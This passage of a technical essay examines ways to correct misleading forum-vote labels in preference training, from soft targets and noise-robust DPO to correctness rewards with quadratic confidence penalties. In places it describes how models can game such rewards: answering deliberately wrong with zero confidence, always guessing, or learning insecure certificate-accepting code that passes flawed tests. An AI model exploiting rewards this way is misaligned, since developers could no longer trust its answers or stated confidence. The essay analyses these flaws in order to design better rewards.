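Edits give more direct pairs. If the old answer's author replaces `urllib2` with `urllib.request`, the developer can label the new version as better than the previous one, as Askell and colleagues did with Wikipedia edits that removed vandalism. This leaves the original label alone and adds a pair in which the obsolete code loses. The edited answer also keeps its 500 votes, which now count toward correct code. But edits can also make code worse. In the study of C and C++ snippets, revisions that changed the number of weaknesses lowered it about seven times in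 ten and raised it the rest of the time.

### Running the code

A developer can check the label directly by running both answers on a current version of Python. The old answer stops with an error because the library is missing, the new one downloads the page, and the developer reverses the label. Checking only the syntax, as Yang and colleagues did with top-scored Python answers, would not be enough, because `import urllib2` is valid syntax in every version of Python and fails only when the program runs.

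Which answer works depends on the Python version. On Python 2.7 the old answer works and the new one fails, because `urllib.request` doesn't exist there. If the asker needed Python 2.7, the old answer is still correct. A developer who wants a chatbot to write current code might prefer the reversed label anyway, but should state the version in the prompt, or the preference model will learn to reject answers that suit older systems.

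If both answers pass or both fail, the check doesn't change the label. All the answers to the file-size question Lundblad answered would fail a test with 999,999 bytes, so that test would not show which was most useful. Many snippets also can't run without repair.

Insecure code can also pass tests. The Java code that accepts every security certificate will pass any test that only connects to a server, and the safe version may fail that test if the server uses a self-signed certificate. Catching the fault requires a test that presents a false certificate and checks that the program rejects it. If the person writing the tests doesn't think of this attack, relabeling answers by their test results could replace a correct label with a wrong one.

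### Soft targets from vote counts

An ordinary preference label treats 500 votes against 60 the same as 15 against 14. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replace the label with a *soft target*, a probability that one answer is better. For answers with v₁ and v₂ votes, the target for the first is

t = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c).

The formula treats each vote as an independent choice between the two answers. Before any votes, the chance that a voter picks the first answer has a Beta(c, c) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. Each vote updates this distribution, and t is the mean of the final one. In effect, each answer starts with c extra votes. The researchers used c = 1, which gives t = 0.52 for 15 votes against 14 and t = 0.91 for 101 against 9.

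Training then moves the model's probability that the first answer wins towards t. With a hard label, t is 1, and the loss on that pair keeps falling however large the lead grows. For the Python pair, t is 501/562, or 0.89, so the loss is lowest when the obsolete answer leads by log(501/61), or about 2.1. Raising c to 1,000 would lower the target to 0.59, but the target would still favour the obsolete answer, because no value of c can bring it below one half.

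Forum votes also don't fit the assumption behind the formula. Nobody who voted before 2018 was choosing between these two answers, because the second one did not exist yet. If the developer counts only the votes since January 2018, the target for the old answer is 41/102, or 0.40, and the label reverses.

Soft targets also make it easier to combine votes with other evidence. The total votes give odds of about 8.2 to 1 in favour of the old answer. If complaints like the one about `urllib2` were ten times as common under the worse answer of a pair as under the better one, a complaint would cut the odds to 0.82 to 1 and the target to 0.45. The factor of ten is invented, and a developer would have to measure the real one on a hand-checked sample.

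The WorldPM results also suggest that a wide margin doesn't make a label more accurate. Soft targets, which Cho and colleagues designed for questions of taste, may therefore suit those questions better than ones with a right answer.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Other methods assume that some fixed share ε of the labels is wrong. Let d be the labelled winner's lead and ℓ(d) = −log sigmoid(d) the usual loss. *Conservative DPO* uses

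(1 − ε) ℓ(d) + ε ℓ(−d).

This is the same as giving every pair a soft target of 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the obsolete Python answer's reward is log 9, or about 2.2, higher than the other answer's, so the method weakens the label without reversing it.

*Robust DPO* tries to cancel the wrong labels instead:

[(1 − ε) ℓ(d) − ε ℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the first answer is really better and a label flips with probability ε. When we average this loss over right and wrong labels, the two ℓ(−d) terms cancel and the coefficients of ℓ(d) sum to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves only ℓ(d), so on average the model trains as if every label were right.

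In terms of win rates, the same correction is p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε), where q is how often an answer wins according to the labels and p is how often it would win without the flips. In the first section's example of random error, ε is 0.2, and the formula converts the correct answer's observed win rate of 64% to the true 73%.

When the error is systematic, the correction makes it worse. The invented voters in that section preferred a confident error to a hedged correct answer 62% of the time. With ε = 0.2, the formula raises this to 70%. Conservative DPO would lower it to 57%, which still favours the error.

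Both methods assume that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled. A developer who knew that most labels were wrong in pairs like the Python one could set ε above one half for those pairs, which would reverse their labels. But finding those pairs requires information about correctness, which the developer could use to change the labels directly.

### A trial on Reddit votes

Cho and colleagues tested all three methods on Stanford's Reddit pairs, using versions of DPO. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers from before and after preference training. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred LLaMA 7B's answers from after training.

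| Training method | Reddit questions | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 42.1% | 32.7% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.3 | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.3 | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| DPO with soft targets from votes | 51.8% | 55.4% |

Ordinary DPO made the model worse, and a fixed allowance for wrong labels reversed most of the decline. Using the actual vote counts added only about three more points. Much of the benefit probably came from stopping the model from indefinitely widening the gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers, which any soft target does. Robust DPO has no such limit on a single pair, which may be why it did badly. For Pythia, a smaller model, soft targets raised the rates by about one point or less, which is within the margin of error.

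The judge gave a preference and wasn't asked to check facts, so these results don't show whether the models became more accurate. Soft targets also pass on whatever traits the clear winners share. On Reddit, answers that won by a wide margin were longer than those that won narrowly, and the models trained with soft targets wrote longer answers than the other models did.

Soft targets don't teach a model when to be confident, either. In one sample, a version of Pythia trained on GPT-4's scores got a multiple-choice question about consumer credit wrong with ordinary DPO and right with soft targets. Both models wrote "Confidence: 95%".

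### Rewarding correct answers

During RLHF, a language model writes new answers, which a developer can check without changing any old labels. Suppose the model sometimes writes `urllib2` code and sometimes `urllib.request`, and a preference model trained on the soft target scores the obsolete `urllib2` code 2.1 points higher. The developer could add a bonus λ to every answer that passes a test on Python 3. The correct code then gets a higher reward only if λ is greater than 2.1, though a smaller bonus still narrows the gap.

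The developer could also drop the preference score and give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which puts the correct answer first regardless of the votes. But then nothing rewards the model for explaining its code clearly. A compromise would be to rank all passing answers above all failing ones and use the preference score only within each group.

None of these rewards depends on how sure an answer sounds, so a model loses nothing by sounding certain. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets no more than a confident error, so a model trained this way does best by always guessing.

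### Why a quadratic penalty works

To make honesty pay, the developer can ask for a stated confidence q between 0 and 1 and subtract a penalty that depends on the result. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts, is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

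The last term doesn't depend on q. The first term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the best policy is to state the true probability. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50%, and 0.30 if it states 100%.

Without the square, the penalty would be 1 − q for a right answer and q for a wrong one, and its expected value would be p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q. A model that is right more than half the time would then minimize its expected penalty by reporting complete confidence (q = 1). The PPO-C correction of Leng and colleagues has the same weakness.

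The penalty alone has a serious flaw. The term p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0, so a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Adding 1 for a correct answer removes the temptation. The expected reward becomes

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

If the model states its confidence honestly, this equals p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore does best by giving its best answer and stating honestly how likely it is to be right.

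Applied to the Python question, with "I think" counted as 70% confidence, the combined reward gives this order:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and firm | 100% | 1 |
| Correct and cautious | 70% | 0.91 |
| Obsolete and cautious | 70% | −0.49 |
| Obsolete and firm | 100% | −1 |

Fein and colleagues recommend this order for reward models. The newer answer beats the accepted one by 1.91 points, and being cautious lowers its score by only 0.09.

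### Training with the combined reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence figure. For one experiment they used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from two passages. They removed one or both of those passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly.

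| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model trained to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward minus quadratic penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

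The model trained only for correctness got 63% right and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. The quadratic penalty lowered accuracy by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. It also made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, raising the AUC from 0.50 to 0.69. The corrections of Leng and colleagues barely changed the AUC.

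The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave that instruction to the model trained only for correctness, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis step from the model trained with the penalty raised its error to 0.09, but cut the length of its responses by more than half.

A second experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. The penalty reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7% with it and 72.9% without it. Showing the model examples of good uncertainty analysis beforehand lowered the error further, to 0.08, but reduced its accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

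A calibrated model can also help choose among its own answers, without a preference model that might favour confident wording. When the HotpotQA model answered each question several times, weighting each answer by its stated confidence was more accurate than taking a simple majority vote or picking the single most confident answer.

The model was still overconfident on unfamiliar subjects. Its average calibration error was 0.21, which is large, and it sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

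### When a wrong answer pays

The penalty must not be too large relative to the correctness reward. If the penalty has weight k and the model honestly reports its probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). With k = 2, this is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. On such questions the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer, or "Unknown", with zero confidence, which earns 0.

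Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A safe reward must satisfy

f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c ≤ 0

for every c between 0 and 1, and f must be at least as large as g when c is close to 0. If h(c) is the common value of the two fractions, the expected reward changes with c at the rate h(c)(c − p). Since h is never positive, the reward can't fall until c reaches p and can't rise after that, so honesty is a best choice. The condition at zero ensures that a right answer is never worth less than a wrong one when both have almost no confidence. For the weighted quadratic penalty, f(0) is 1 − k and g(0) is 0, so k must not exceed 1.

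They tested this on three small models. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions with two passages removed at random. Neither removed passage was needed for the easy questions, and both were needed for the hard ones.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness, quadratic penalty, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
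| Correctness, quadratic penalty, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness, logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Quadratic penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The logarithmic penalty for stated confidence c is −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. A model also does best under this penalty by reporting its true confidence, but the penalty has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the reward for being right. In theory, a model trained with it should give up on any question it has less than about a 65% chance of answering correctly. Cutting the penalty to about a fifth of its size restored accuracy.

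The theory doesn't predict every result, and the right incentives don't guarantee that training will find the best policy. Doubling the quadratic penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems, even on hard ones that the model solved only a third of the time. On another set, it brought accuracy to zero, even on easy problems that the model could solve half the time. Tan and colleagues designed a reward to make models more cautious, and although it meets all the conditions for safety, it also lowered accuracy on those easy problems from 53% to 33%.

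Someone who asks for code may prefer "Unknown" to an answer with a 40% chance of working. The researchers treat that reply as cheating because they wanted the model's best attempt, and they don't settle when a model should abstain. A developer who wants a model to abstain below some level of confidence can build that into the reward.

### Tried on forum votes, or only proposed

| Correction | Effect on the Python pair | Trials so far |
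|---|---|---|
| Votes weighted by age | Weakens or reverses the label, depending on the formula | Stack Overflow tested it for sorting answers, not for training |
| Votes per person who looked | Reverses it | Researchers have estimated position effects on Stack Exchange; apparently no training |
| Keep only pairs with a later winner | Removes the pair | Preference models trained on Reddit votes |
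| Complaints in comments | Weaken the label or remove the pair | Studies of the site only |
| Edits | Leave the label alone, add a new pair | Training on Wikipedia edits |
| Running the code | Reverses the label on Python 3 | Training on generated functions with tests; only syntax checks on forum answers |
| Soft targets | Weaken the label to 89% | Language models trained on Reddit votes |
| Noise-robust losses | Weaken the label (conservative DPO) or keep its direction (robust DPO) | Language models trained on Reddit votes |
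| Correctness reward, with or without a confidence penalty | Leaves the label alone, rewards the newer answer more | Training on questions with answer keys |

Most of the corrections that people have tried on forum votes don't require establishing which answer is right. They weaken or discard the label on the Python pair. The trials measured agreement with voters or with GPT-4, not whether the model stopped preferring popular wrong answers. The obvious next experiment would use pairs of answers that someone has run on a current version of Python to compare preference models trained with and without each correction.

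### Questions without a test

A correctness reward needs a reference answer or a test, and most forum questions have neither. A developer could use the accepted answer as the reference instead, but for the Python question, the confident `urllib2` answer would then get the full reward of 1, and the cautious correct answer would get −0.49. The quadratic penalty would still work as designed, but it would teach the model to estimate the chance that an asker would accept its answer.

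The same applies to any flawed check. If code that accepts every certificate passes the tests, the model learns to write such code and state high confidence in it, because p is the probability of passing the tests. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the evaluation can carry over into a model's stated confidence.

The experiments also used short answers that were either right or wrong. A forum answer may contain working code, a false explanation of why it works and a good warning about an empty list, and a single confidence figure can't describe all three. People don't usually state their confidence as a percentage, so a developer who wanted to reward "I've only tested it on 3.6" would need to convert the phrase into a number or score each claim separately.

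There may never be a usable way to test answers to questions about tax, cooking or how to organise a large program. A developer could train on questions whose answers can be tested and hope that the model's caution carries over. Damani and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Compared with using the correctness reward alone, their training on HotpotQA halved the calibration error on six other benchmarks. But those benchmarks also had answer keys, which were needed to measure the improvement.
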